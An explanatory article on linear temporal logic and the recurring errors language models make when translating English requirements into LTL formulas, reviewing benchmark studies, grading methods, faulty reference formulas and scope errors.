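# Recurring language-model errors in translating requirements into temporal logic

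## Linear temporal logic and the path from an English requirement to a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how a system behaves over time. Engineers can use it to write requirements that a computer can check against a design, such as that two traffic lights are never green together, or that a lift always comes after somebody has called it. Amir Pnueli introduced the logic in the 1970s. *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (Lidell and Piterman, 2026) attributes LTL's appeal partly to a balance between how much it can express and how hard it is to compute with.

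Requirements are usually first written in English, and translating them into formulas takes time and expertise, so researchers have tried using large language models to do it. The models often produce a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning. In *nl2spec* (2023), Cosler, Hahn and colleagues gave the sentence "whenever a holds, b holds as well" to Codex, a 2022 OpenAI model, which returned a formula requiring both a and b to hold all the time. Newer models do better but still often fail on hard material. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), Bayat, Ozay and colleagues tested five models on a benchmark of 5,900 sentence-formula pairs. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, translated about 69% correctly when the prompt included a few worked examples. However, a program generated the benchmark's formulas at random, and some are far more complex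 than an ordinary requirement, so this result is not a reliable estimate of the error rate in everyday use.

### Traces and propositions

LTL treats time as a series of separate steps. The smallest units of a formula are atomic propositions, basic statements that are true or false at each step. The documentation of Spot, a software library for LTL, uses door_open and light_on as examples. A trace is an infinite sequence of states, each listing the propositions that are true at that step:

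{door_open, light_on}, {light_on}, {}, {}, …

In this trace, the door is open only at the first step, the light is on for two steps, and afterwards neither proposition is true. The dots mean that the last state repeats forever. Traces are infinite because many systems, such as traffic controllers, have no planned end.

Four Boolean connectives combine propositions within a single step: ¬p (not p), p ∧ q (p and q), p ∨ q (p or q, or both) and p → q (if p, then q). A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the first step, so door_open → light_on by itself constrains only the first step. A formula needs temporal operators to constrain later steps.

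### Operators for the future and the past

The truth conditions for the four future operators below follow Jackson's *Linear Temporal Logic* (2023), a set of University of Edinburgh lecture slides. Those for the four past operators follow Benedetti and Cimatti's *Bounded Model Checking for Past LTL*.

| Formula | Name | Holds at a step if |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next | p holds at the following step |
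| F p | eventually | p holds at this step or a later one |
| G p | always | p holds at this step and every later one |
| p U q | until | q holds at this step or a later one, and p holds at every step from this one up to just before it |
| Y p | yesterday | a previous step exists and p holds there |
| O p | once | p holds at this step or an earlier one |
| H p | historically | p holds at this step and every earlier one |
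| p S q | since | q holds at this step or an earlier one, and p holds at every step after it, up to and including this one |

Every operator in the table except X and Y includes the present step, so a proposition that is true now already satisfies "eventually". English speakers may not expect this.

The future operator "until", written p U q, holds at step i if there is some j ≥ i such that q holds at j and p holds at every k with i ≤ k < j. The trace {p}, {p}, {q}, {}, … satisfies p U q. The trace {p}, {p}, … does not, because q never holds. In English, "until" often doesn't imply that the second event will happen. For example, a door that stays locked until somebody enters the code may stay locked forever. Weak until, written p W q, expresses this reading and is short for (p U q) ∨ G p.

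Temporal operators can be nested, and their order affects the meaning. G F p means that p holds infinitely often, while F G p means that from some point on p holds at every step. A trace in which p is true only at every other step satisfies G F p but violates F G p. The temporal depth of a formula is the largest number of temporal operators nested inside one another, so both formulas have a temporal depth of two.

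The past operators mirror the future ones, except that the past has a beginning. The first step has no previous step, so Y p is false there whatever p is. This means ¬Y p and Y ¬p differ at the first step, where ¬Y p is true and Y ¬p is false. Benedetti and Cimatti also define a second operator, Z, which is true at the first step and otherwise identical to Y.

The logic does not need past operators, because every formula that contains them has a future-only counterpart that the same traces satisfy. However, the counterpart can be exponentially longer and is often harder to get right. In a paper about past operators, the specialists Benedetti and Cimatti express "if a problem is diagnosed, then a failure must have previously occurred" as G(problem → O failure), and mistakenly give ¬(¬failure U problem) as its future-only counterpart. The two formulas differ on the trace {failure, problem},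 {}, …. The first is true because O includes the present step. The second is false because problem is true at the first step, which immediately satisfies the until that the formula negates. The model checker NuSMV accepts past operators, but Spot supports only future ones.

### Implication and vacuous truth

In an implication p → q, p is the antecedent and q the consequent. The whole is shorthand for ¬p ∨ q, which gives it this truth table:

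| p | q | p → q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

The last two rows cause much trouble. Take the requirement "whenever the alarm sounds, the valve closes at the next step", or G(alarm → X closed). On a trace where the alarm never sounds, the antecedent is false at every step, so the formula is true even if the valve is stuck open. Logicians call an implication vacuously true when it holds only because its antecedent is false.

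Vacuous truth is common in practice. Ball and Kupferman's *Vacuity in Testing* quotes an estimate by Beer and colleagues that about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. Every such pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment. The estimate comes from one group's experience with hardware and does not cover language models.

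### One requirement, from sentence to formula

Consider the sentence "every request is eventually granted". The translator first chooses propositions: r for "a request occurs at this step" and g for "a grant occurs at this step". "Every" has to cover requests at any time, so G goes in front, and its scope, the part of the formula to which it applies, is all the rest. Inside that scope the sentence is a conditional, although the word "if" does not appear in it: where there is a request, something must follow. That gives r → …. "Eventually" belongs to the grant alone, counted from the step of the request, so the consequent is F g. The result is

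G(r → F g)

or, read back into English, "at every step, if there is a request, then there is a grant at that step or later".

The trace {r}, {}, {g}, {}, … satisfies the formula. The trace {r}, {g}, {r}, {}, … violates it because the first request gets a grant but the second, at the third step, never does.

This is the textbook translation, but it is only one reading of the sentence. Aiba, Waga and colleagues (2025), in *A Variety of Request-Response Specifications*, point out that on {r}, {r}, {g}, {}, … a single grant settles both requests. That suits a diner who waves twice at a waiter, but not a vending machine where each request is a coin. The formula also allows grants that nobody requested. Aiba and colleagues sort the possible intentions into six types by whether requests may pile up, whether one response settles all of them, and whether responses may come unrequested. Two of the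 six require counting the pending requests, which LTL cannot do. A reference formula, the one treated as correct in a study, therefore records a decision about meaning that the English may have left open.

### Why parentheses matter

Without parentheses, a formula's meaning depends on operator precedence, the convention for which operators take their arguments first. In Jackson's version, ¬, X, F and G bind most tightly, then U and W, then ∧ and ∨, and → comes last. In Katoen (2019), one-place operators likewise bind more tightly than two-place ones, and U binds more tightly than ∧, ∨ and implication.

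Without its parentheses, the request formula becomes G r → F g, which by these rules means (G r) → (F g): if there is a request at every step, then there is a grant at some point. The trace {r}, {}, {}, … satisfies it vacuously, although the system never grants the only request it receives. Cosler and colleagues' basic prompt includes two worked translations for the model to imitate, and one of them renders "Every request r is eventually followed by a grant g" as exactly this unparenthesised string.

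Operator precedence also varies between sources. In *LTL operator precedence rules* (December 2022), Finkbeiner told students on a university course that the precedence in the lecture notes did not match popular textbooks. Changing the notes to agree with the textbooks also changed the meaning of formulas in that week's exercises. The syntax page of the verification tool LTSmin places U below implication in its table for a related logic. Under that order, p → q U r groups as (p → q) U r, where the textbook grouping is p → (q U r). On a trace where nothing is ever true, the textbook version holds vacuously because p is false, while the other fails because r never holds. Explicit parentheses prevent this ambiguity, even when they are redundant.

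### Equivalent, stronger and weaker formulas

Two formulas are equivalent if they allow exactly the same traces, even if they look different. For example, ¬F g ("never eventually a grant") is equivalent to G ¬g ("always no grant"). Some apparent ambiguities are harmless for this reason. Cosler and colleagues give "a holds until b holds or always a holds" as a sentence with unclear precedence, but its two obvious groupings, (a U b) ∨ G a and a U (b ∨ G a), are equivalent, because if a holds until a point from which it always holds, then a holds throughout.

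One formula is stronger than another, and the other is weaker, if it allows only some of the traces that the other allows. G(r → (r U g)), which requires the request to stay raised until the grant comes, is stronger than G(r → F g). The trace {r}, {}, {g}, {}, … satisfies only the second. The misgrouped (G r) → (F g) is weaker than the intended G(r → F g). Any trace that satisfies the intended formula also satisfies the misgrouped one, because a request at every step includes a request at the first step, which the intended formula requires to be granted. The reverse fails because the trace {r}, {}, {}, … satisfies the misgrouped formula, since r does not hold at every step, but violates the intended one, since the request is never granted.

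It may also be that neither formula implies the other. A trace with no requests and no grants satisfies G(r → F g) and violates F g, while the trace {g}, {r}, {}, … does the opposite. Spot can test implication and equivalence between formulas automatically, and Bayat and colleagues used it to grade their models' translations.

### What tools do with the formula

A model checker determines whether every trace of a system model satisfies a formula. In the NuSMV tutorial, two processes compete for a "critical" region that only one may occupy at a time. NuSMV confirms that the two are never inside together. It also finds that the request-style formula G(entering → F critical) fails for the first process, and prints a counterexample, a trace that violates the formula. In this trace, the second process enters and leaves the region forever, and the first gets a turn only while the region is occupied.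 Monitoring checks a system's behaviour while it runs. *Reelay* (2026) describes a monitoring tool built on past operators, a natural choice when the only evidence is what has happened so far. Synthesis builds a controller from a formula. Bayat and colleagues synthesise controllers from formulas that a language model has translated, after asking the user to confirm an English back-translation.

In all three uses, the guarantee applies only to the formula as written. Suppose an engineer wants G(r → F g) but the translation is (G r) → (F g). A system that grants one request and drops all the others satisfies the second formula. The model checker returns "true", with no counterexample for the engineer to inspect, and a synthesis tool could build that system. Formulas that are too strong are somewhat easier to catch, because a correct system may fail them, and the counterexample then shows behaviour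 that the engineer recognises as harmless.

Research on translation also covers three languages related to LTL. Signal temporal logic (STL) adapts LTL to continuous signals such as speed or temperature. SystemVerilog assertions (SVA) are a specification language for hardware designs, based partly on LTL. Computation tree logic (CTL) describes the branching tree of a system's possible futures. Its operators specify whether a condition must hold on all paths (A) or on at least one (E), so AG EF p means that the system can always reach a state where p holds.

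## How studies decide that a translation is wrong

A verification tool works from the formula, not the English requirement, so researchers need a separate standard to count translation errors. They usually collect English sentences with reference formulas, ask a language model to translate the sentences, and compare its output with the references. The error rate they report depends on the model, how they compare formulas, and whether they accept more than one reading of the English.

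### Comparing strings and comparing meanings

The simplest comparison is exact string matching, in which a translation counts as correct only if it has the same symbols in the same order as the reference. This rejects many correct translations. Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, discuss the sentence "No more than one thread can have the lock". If x1 means that one thread has the lock and x2 that another does, the usual formula for a single step is ¬(x1 ∧ x2). A model produced a longer formula that enumerated cases instead. For two threads, a full list of the permitted cases is

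(x1 ∧ ¬x2) ∨ (¬x1 ∧ x2) ∨ (¬x1 ∧ ¬x2)

This is equivalent to ¬(x1 ∧ x2), but comparing the strings would not show it. Giving partial credit for shared symbols doesn't solve the problem. Without its last case, the list requires that exactly one thread has the lock, which wrongly rules out the harmless trace {}, {}, …. If the full list were the reference, a similarity score would probably still rank the shortened list above the correct ¬(x1 ∧ x2).

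Danso and colleagues found that 18.7% of translations had exactly the same structure as the reference, while 24.37% were equivalent to it. If both percentages cover the same outputs, structural matching would have rejected almost a quarter of the equivalent translations. High string-matching scores can also mislead. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier systems often scored above 90% on exact matching. Its main objection is that these scores typically cover sentences with placeholders for the propositions, so they don't show whether a system can connect each proposition to a variable in a real design.

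A better comparison uses entailment. Formula A entails formula B if every trace that satisfies A also satisfies B. To test this, a researcher can use a model checker to check whether A → B holds on all traces of a system with no constraints, in which every proposition may be true or false at every step. If it doesn't, the counterexample is a trace that satisfies A and violates B. Running the test in both directions has four possible outcomes. In the table, the sentence is "whenever a holds, b holds as well" and the reference is G(a → b).

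| Reference entails output | Output entails reference | Result | Example of an output |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | equivalent | G(¬b → ¬a) |
| yes | no | output is weaker | a → b |
| no | yes | output is stronger | G(a ∧ b) |
| no | no | neither implies the other | G(b → a) |

The two-way test is exact and automatic, and it shows the direction of an error. However, it doesn't identify the model's mistake, and it treats the reference as correct even when it isn't. It also works only when both formulas use the same propositions.

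### Thirty-six hard sentences

For nl2spec in 2023, Cosler and colleagues asked five experts for sentences that they thought would challenge a neural translator. The experts supplied 36 sentences, each with the formula they had in mind. Each sentence had at most five propositions, named a to e. A translation counted as correct only if it matched the expert's intended meaning, even where the sentence could be read another way.

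With two worked examples in the prompt, Codex translated 16 of the 36 correctly. Bloom, an open model with 176 billion parameters, translated 5 correctly, all of which Codex also got right. The researchers then tested how much a person could improve Codex's results. Their tool makes the model list its sub-translations, which are pairs of an English phrase and the matching piece of formula, and the user can edit these before the model tries again. When Codex returned G(a ∧ b) for "whenever a holds, b holds as well", they changed the piece for "b holds as well" to "→ b", and the model then produced the intended implication. With at most three rounds of edits, they repaired 15 of the 20 failures, for a total of 31 correct translations. But the researchers made the edits themselves and knew the intended answers, so this total measures how easily an informed user can steer the tool and is little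 evidence of how well Codex translates.

Codex also reached 21 successes without any editing when the prompt included four of the benchmark's sentences with their answers. Those four sentences stayed in the test, and Codex had previously failed on three of them, so they could account for three of the five additional successes.

Cosler and colleagues published some of the wrong formulas, which are useful examples, but they didn't sort the failures into types or count them. The experts chose the sentences for their difficulty, so 16 out of 36 is not an estimate of performance on ordinary requirements. Other researchers have still reused the sentences. English and colleagues combined the 36 pairs with seven of their own and turned them into templates. They filled these with actions from a warehouse, a rescue mission and a set of traffic lights to generate thousands of new test sentences.

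Andresel, Mateis and colleagues ran the original 36 sentences through Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, in March 2026 (*LTLGUARD*). Their tool looks up similar sentences in a stored collection and adds them, with their formulas, to the prompt. They scored the output twice, first by the original strict rule and then by a looser one that also accepted plausible alternative readings.

| Model and setting | Correct of 36, expert's reading only | Correct of 36, plausible alternatives accepted |
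|---|---|---|
| Bloom | 5 | not scored |
| Codex | 16 | not scored |
| Codex, four benchmark sentences in the prompt | 21 | not scored |
| Codex, with human edits | 31 | not scored |
| Qwen2.5-14B in LTLGuard, overlapping examples removed | 18 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B in LTLGuard, overlapping examples kept | 27 | 28 |

The last two rows differ because 15 of the 137 stored examples had the same structure as sentences in the test. Removing them reduced the number of correct answers by nine under strict scoring, but by only five when Andresel and colleagues accepted alternatives. So some of the benefit of the overlapping examples came from showing the model which reading the experts preferred, rather than from helping it with LTL.

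Two of the nl2spec researchers, Daniel Mendoza and Caroline Trippel, later excluded the benchmark from their evaluation in *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) because they considered it unrepresentative of real requirements.

### Testing entailment on a larger scale

Danso and colleagues published the largest of the three main studies in April 2026. They tested seven models, all now old: three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini), three from Google (Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the test sentences, 141 came from textbooks and similar sources, and 306 came from Little Tricky Logic, a published collection of requirements that are easy to mistranslate. The researchers supplied the propositions so that NuSMV could test entailment in both directions.

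They also varied the prompt. A minimal version listed the operators, and a detailed version added a grammar and the truth conditions. A third version defined the operators as Python classes and asked the model to write the formula as a Python expression. Each version came with or without worked examples, or with a request that the model revise its first answer. The detailed prompt forbids past operators and then, in the next sentence, lists them among the permitted symbols, which may have caused some errors.

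On average across all settings, 24.37% of the translations were equivalent to the reference. The best result was 72.13%, for a Claude Sonnet model with the Python prompt. Part of this gap arises because the average includes weak combinations, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo with the detailed prompt and worked examples, which scored 15%.

The other part comes from the treatment of unusable outputs. Some formulas were malformed or had the wrong propositions, so NuSMV could not compare them with the reference. Danso and colleagues say they excluded these formulas from the accuracy figures, but in their detailed results they count most of them as wrong. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the Python prompt and worked examples, they list 269 equivalent formulas, 145 that were not equivalent and 456 that NuSMV could not compare. They give the accuracy as 33.29%, but it would be 65% without the 456.

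The same problem affects the overall average. Across all models and settings, the detailed counts add up to 7,442 equivalent formulas, 8,302 that were not equivalent and 8,926 that NuSMV could not compare. The equivalent formulas are 30% of the total but 47% of those that NuSMV could compare. Two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, produced 94% of the outputs that it could not compare. Most settings for these two models also have nearly twice as many outputs as there were sentences. This looks more like a data-processing fault than an inability to write LTL, although the published figures are not enough to confirm it. The 24% is therefore a poor guide to how often a usable formula has the wrong meaning. For these models and sentences, about half is a better estimate.

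Danso and colleagues also infer from their soundness and completeness results that models tend to over-specify, meaning that they write formulas that are too strong, but the study's definitions imply the opposite. An output is sound if the reference entails it, which was true of 34.45% of outputs, and complete if it entails the reference, which was true of 31.51%. The 24.37% of outputs that are equivalent to the reference pass both tests. Subtracting them leaves about 10% of outputs that are weaker than the reference and about 7% that are stronger.

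The labels may not be reliable either. A note in the summary of key findings uses "completeness" for the direction that the main results call soundness, so the authors may have swapped the two terms at some point. If so, their conclusion would be right. Either way, a difference of three percentage points across such varied settings is weak evidence of a general tendency.

A smaller test in the same paper gave a slightly clearer result. Danso and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 56 sentences from Little Tricky Logic, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no longer available. With the propositions supplied, between 46% and 54% of its translations were equivalent to the reference, depending on the prompt. The reference entailed the output in 71% to 77% of cases, and the output entailed the reference in 54% to 67%. By the paper's definitions, the newer model's errors were more often too weak than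 too strong. On 56 security requirements, also with the propositions supplied, which kind of error was more common depended on the prompt. Percentages for these requirements, such as 53.12 and 59.38, correspond to 17 and 19 out of 32, so NuSMV could probably compare only 32 of the 56 translations.

The entailment test can't show what kind of mistake produced a wrong formula. To find out, Danso and colleagues read through incorrect outputs and concluded that the main problem was temporal operators with the wrong scope. Their conclusion is a judgement and has less support than the equivalence figures.

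### Grading by hand

Newcomb and Ochoa (August 2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, took the opposite approach, using few sentences and close reading. They chose 15 requirements from seven real software specifications and gave them to six models, with two worked examples in the prompt. Each model translated each requirement five times in separate sessions, producing 450 formulas. The models chose their own propositions, so someone would have had to match up the names before running an automatic entailment test. The researchers instead graded every formula by hand. They used reference formulas they had written beforehand only as guides, and accepted other formulas that captured the requirement.

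Their main measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled translations is correct. If c of n samples are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose that two of five translations are correct. Then pass@1 is 0.4. Of the ten possible sets of three translations, only one consists entirely of wrong ones, so pass@3 is 0.9. Pass@5 is 1.

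| Model | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass@5 | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| GPT 5-mini | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.43 |

About three quarters of the formulas were correct, a much better result than Danso and colleagues reported. However, the two studies used different models, sentences and grading, so the improvement can't all be credited to newer models. Pass@1 is the relevant column for an engineer who can't judge between several candidate formulas.

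Self-consistency is the share of pairs among the five translations that match. For this measure, Newcomb and Ochoa used a form of string matching in which two formulas matched only if they were identical apart from proposition names and redundant parentheses. GPT 5.2 had the best pass@1 but the lowest self-consistency, partly because it expressed the same meaning in different ways. A low self-consistency score is therefore not evidence that a model keeps changing its interpretation.

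Hand grading has the advantage that the grader can record why each formula is wrong. Newcomb and Ochoa sorted the faults into nine categories and counted them, and a formula could have several. The counts need careful reading because some categories concern style, such as wording a proposition negatively or defining one that the formula never uses. These faults need not change which traces the formula allows, but Newcomb and Ochoa marked any formula with one as incorrect. Danso and colleagues would have accepted an equivalent formula regardless of its style.

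The scores for each requirement imply about 114 wrong formulas, and 47 of these came from two of the 15 requirements. Replacing those two could have changed the ranking of error types. Difficulty was hard to predict. The researchers had rated one of the two as medium, while every model translated a different requirement, rated hard, correctly all five times.

Graders can also be too lenient. One formula GPT 5.2 wrote for the first requirement was (f ∨ ¬a) → X e. It has no G in front, so it applies only at the first step of a trace, but the graders passed it along with the other 29 translations of that requirement. Unless the requirement concerns only the moment when the system starts, a two-way entailment test against a reference beginning with G would have marked this formula as too weak. The paper reports no measure of agreement between graders, so it is unclear how many of the 450 decisions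 another expert would have made differently.

### Errors and ambiguous requirements

A translation that differs from the reference isn't always wrong. One of the nl2spec sentences is "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The expert meant G(a → (b ∨ X b)), so that b holds either at the same step as a or at the next one. Codex returned G(a → X X b), which puts b exactly two steps later. At least two other readings seem just as natural, that b holds at both of the next two steps or that it holds at one or the other. The table shows how the four readings differ on traces in which a holds only at the first step.

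| Trace | b ∨ X b (expert) | X X b (Codex) | X b ∧ X X b (both steps) | X b ∨ X X b (either step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b}, {}, {}, {}, … | true | false | false | false |
| {a}, {b}, {}, {}, … | true | false | false | true |
| {a}, {}, {b}, {}, … | false | true | false | true |
| {a}, {b}, {b}, {}, … | true | true | true | true |

Cosler and colleagues present this sentence as an example of ambiguity, but under their scoring rule all three alternatives to the expert's formula count as failures. They found at least 9 ambiguous sentences among the 36. In the LTLGuard experiment without overlapping examples, 5 of the 18 strict failures were plausible alternative readings.

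One of the ambiguous sentences is "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually." The reference is G(¬(a ∧ b) → F c), which requires c to hold eventually whenever at least one of a and b is false. Without a similar example in the prompt, Qwen2.5-14B returned G((¬a ∧ ¬b) → F c), which requires this only when both are false. The trace {a}, {a}, … violates the reference because c never holds, but it satisfies the model's formula vacuously because a is always true. Many English speakers would probably read the sentence as the model did. When Andresel and colleagues added such an example, the model's answer matched the reference, and when they changed the formula in the example, the answer changed with it.

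Mendoza and colleagues call a requirement ambiguous if experts would accept formulas for it that differ in meaning, and a formula erroneous if no expert would find it plausible. They applied these definitions when evaluating ARTEMIS, a tool that helps users choose between candidate formulas. They asked three domain experts to list every reasonable interpretation of 182 real requirements in three collections. Some requirements had only one interpretation, and at least one requirement for a medical ventilator had 64. They counted an output as correct if it was equivalent to any formula listed for that requirement.

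Accepting any interpretation on the experts' lists is fairer to the models, but it also makes success easier. Mendoza and colleagues also allowed ten attempts per requirement and required only one plausible formula. That suits a tool whose user makes the final choice, but it doesn't show that a model would find the intended formula unaided. When 64 formulas are acceptable, most of them are not what the engineer meant. The lists may also be incomplete. The experts wrote their interpretations in FRETish, a restricted form of English with fixed translations into temporal logic, so they could not include a reading that FRETish cannot express.

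Studies also disagree about whether "if" means "whenever". One nl2spec sentence begins "If b holds then, in the next step", and the expert's formula has no G in front, so it applies only when b holds at the first step. English and colleagues have a template that begins "If prop_1 holds and prop_2 holds next", and its reference formula does start with G. A model that always adds G would fail on the first sentence and pass on the second, although the wording gives no reason to treat them differently. A count of "missing G" errors therefore depends partly on which convention the reference formulas follow.

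### Faulty reference formulas

Sometimes the reference is wrong. Andresel and colleagues could not interpret one nl2spec sentence: "a must always hold, but if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover". The reference formula, ¬G ¬(a ∧ X a), didn't help. It is equivalent to F(a ∧ X a), which only requires a to hold at two consecutive steps at some point. The trace {a}, {a}, {}, {}, … satisfies it, although a fails at the third step and never recovers. The trace {a}, {}, {a}, {}, … violates it, although every failure of a lasts just one step. It is hard to find a reading of the English that fits both results. They kept the sentence in their test and treated it as an unavoidable error, which lowers a model's maximum score to 35 out of 36.

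The nl2spec benchmark uses the same formula as its reference translation of another sentence, "not a holds at most two timestamps". The trace {a}, {a}, {}, {}, … shows the problem here too, since it satisfies the formula even though a is false at infinitely many steps.

Its reference formula for "a releases b" is also doubtful. "Release" is a standard LTL operator, under which b must hold up to and including the first step where a holds, or forever if a never does. Written with until, this is (b U (a ∧ b)) ∨ G b. The printed reference is (b U (b ∧ ¬a)) ∨ G b, with a negated. On the trace {b}, {}, {}, …, the standard formula is false because a never holds and b stops holding after the first step. The reference is true because b holds without a at the first step. A model that gave the standard definition would therefore have been marked wrong.

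Cosler and colleagues could not get their tool to translate five sentences within three attempts, including all three of these, and they attribute the failures to advanced operators and hidden temporal meaning. For these three, errors in the references are at least as likely a cause. Three doubtful references out of 36 could shift a score by eight percentage points, about the difference between Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hand-graded study.

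Reusing a benchmark can spread its faults. When English and colleagues built their larger datasets from the nl2spec pairs, they had GPT-4o remove nonsensical or incorrect sentences. This check didn't cover the formulas, so it might catch the sentence that nobody could interpret but would miss a clear sentence paired with the wrong formula. A template based on such a pair would repeat the mistake with every sentence generated from it.

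## Temporal operators applied to the wrong part of the sentence

In a scope error, the formula may have the right propositions and operators, but an operator applies to the wrong part of it. English indicates scope loosely, through word order, commas and what the listener finds plausible. LTL uses parentheses, and moving one pair can change the formula's meaning. An engineer who only checks that the formula contains an "always", an "if" and an "until" will miss the error.

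### "Always" covering only the condition

Take the sentence "whenever a holds, b holds until c does". "Whenever" makes a claim about every step, so G has to cover the whole conditional:

G(a → (b U c))

A translator who attaches G to the antecedent alone gets

(G a) → (b U c)

This means "if a holds at every step, then b holds from the start until c does". It is true on the trace {}, {a}, {}, … because a is false at the first step. The intended formula is false on the same trace because it requires a → (b U c) to hold at every step. That conditional fails at the second step, where a is true but b U c is false because c never holds.

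The misgrouped formula is true on the same trace. Its antecedent, G a, is false because a fails at the first step, so the implication holds vacuously. It also holds on any other trace where a fails even once, whatever b and c do. If a stands for an occasional event, such as a button press, it will fail at some step in practically every run, and the misgrouped formula then places no constraint on b or c.

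The formula (G a) → (b U c) is still the correct translation of a different sentence, "if a always holds, then b holds until c does". One of the 36 nl2spec sentences has this structure. If every a is eventually followed by a b, then c must hold infinitely often, which translates to (G(a → F b)) → G F c. The first G must apply only to the antecedent, so a model can't avoid scope errors by always putting G around the whole formula.

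### "Or" inside or outside "next"

Another nl2spec sentence begins "If b holds then, in the next step, c holds until a holds" and ends "or always c holds". The expert's formula, as Cosler and colleagues give it, is

b → X((c U a) ∨ G c)

Both alternatives are inside the scope of X, so both start at the second step. Suppose a translator closes the parentheses too early and leaves the last clause outside:

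(b → X(c U a)) ∨ G c

Now "always c" starts at the first step. The table shows where this matters.

| Trace | b → X((c U a) ∨ G c) | (b → X(c U a)) ∨ G c |
|---|---|---|
| {b}, {c}, {c}, … | true | false |
| {b, c}, {c}, {c}, … | true | true |
| {b}, {c}, {a}, … | true | true |
| {b}, {}, {}, … | false | false |

On the first trace, c holds at every step from the second onward, as the sentence requires. The misgrouped formula is false because a never holds and c does not hold at the first step, where the sentence does not require it.

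Scope errors can make a formula either stronger or weaker than intended. The misgrouped formula is stronger than the expert's, whereas (G a) → (b U c) is weaker than the intended one.

Of the two parentheses that moved, only the one that took G c out of the scope of X changed the meaning. The misgrouped formula is equivalent to b → (X(c U a) ∨ G c), which keeps "always c" in the consequent but outside X, because (p → q) ∨ r and p → (q ∨ r) always have the same truth value. A reader short of time should therefore first check where the scope of each temporal operator ends.

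### Four kinds of scope error

Scope errors can be sorted by what has happened to the operator. The wrong formulas in this table are illustrations, not recorded model outputs.

| Error | Intended formula | Wrong formula | Separating trace | Intended | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator reaches too little | G(a → (b U c)) | (G a) → (b U c) | {}, {a}, {}, … | false | true |
| Operator reaches too far | (G(a → F b)) → G F c | G((a → F b) → G F c) | {a}, {}, {}, … | true | false |
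| Wrong nesting order | F G p | G F p | p at every other step | false | true |
| Flattened nesting | F(p ∧ F q) | F p ∧ F q | {q}, {p}, {}, … | false | true |

The example with X in the previous section also belongs in the first row, since X reached too little.

Applying an operator to too much of a formula can remove part of the requirement. The nl2spec sentence "If b holds at some point, a has to hold somewhere beforehand" has the reference (F b) → (¬b U (a ∧ ¬b)). Applying F to the whole implication instead gives F(b → (¬b U (a ∧ ¬b))). At any step where b is true, the until is false, because both of its sides require b to be false. The implication therefore reduces to ¬b, and the whole formula to F ¬b, "at some point b is false", so a no longer has any effect. The formula is true on the trace {b}, {}, {}, …, even though b holds at the first step and a never holds.

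Nesting order matters for F and G but not for every pair of operators. For example, X F p is equivalent to F X p, and X G p is equivalent to G X p. Cosler and colleagues explain in their prompt that GF means "infinitely often" but don't explain FG, and they attribute some of the failed translations in their test to this omission. They don't print those translations, so it is unclear whether Codex swapped the two operators or made a different error.

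Flattening turns a nested condition into separate ones. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives F(landmark ∧ F red) for a robot that has to pass a landmark before ending up in the red room. The flattened version, F landmark ∧ F red, also allows the robot to visit the red room first and never return.

Ma and colleagues also print a flattened translation by GPT-4o, from a real aerospace requirement. While a navigation system uses two inertial modules (d), the input angle must be a weighted average of their readings (w), unless the system switches to a single module (s) or the GPS signal returns (g). Their reference and GPT-4o's output are, in these letters:

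- Reference: G(d → (w U (s ∨ g)))
- GPT-4o: G((d ∧ ¬s ∧ ¬g) → w)

GPT-4o moved the exception out of the "until" and into the antecedent, where it matters only at the current step. On the trace {d, w}, {}, {s}, {}, …, the average stops one step before the switch. The reference formula is false on this trace, but GPT-4o's formula is true because d is false at the second step. Ma and colleagues report a consistent result using nl2spec.

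The difference is real, but the example is weaker than it looks. On the trace {d, w}, {d, w}, …, the system stays in dual mode forever and always uses the average, which seems to satisfy the requirement. The reference formula is false on this trace because U requires that a switch or a GPS signal eventually occurs. Weak until would avoid this by dropping that condition. If dual mode also lasts until one of those two events, as it may in the real system, GPT-4o's formula allows the same traces as the version with weak until, and the flattening would be harmless.

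### How much of the failure is due to scope

Danso and colleagues' April 2026 study gives the most prominent estimate of how much scope matters. For the seven older models, they report 57.2% overlap with the reference on propositions, 36.7% agreement on operators and 18.7% exact agreement on structure. They conclude that misplaced and wrongly nested temporal operators are the main failure.

The three figures don't establish this. The paper doesn't define the measures, and 57.2% is surprisingly low for a task in which the prompt supplied the propositions. Only about half of the outputs were well formed, so unusable ones may have lowered all three figures. The formula (G a) → (b U c) has the same propositions and operators as G(a → (b U c)). If operator agreement compares which operators two formulas contain, this error would count as correct on the first two measures and fail only the third.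 A pure scope error would then contribute to the drop from 36.7% to 18.7%, but so would a harmless rewording. The drop from 57.2% to 36.7% would have to come from something else, such as missing or substituted operators.

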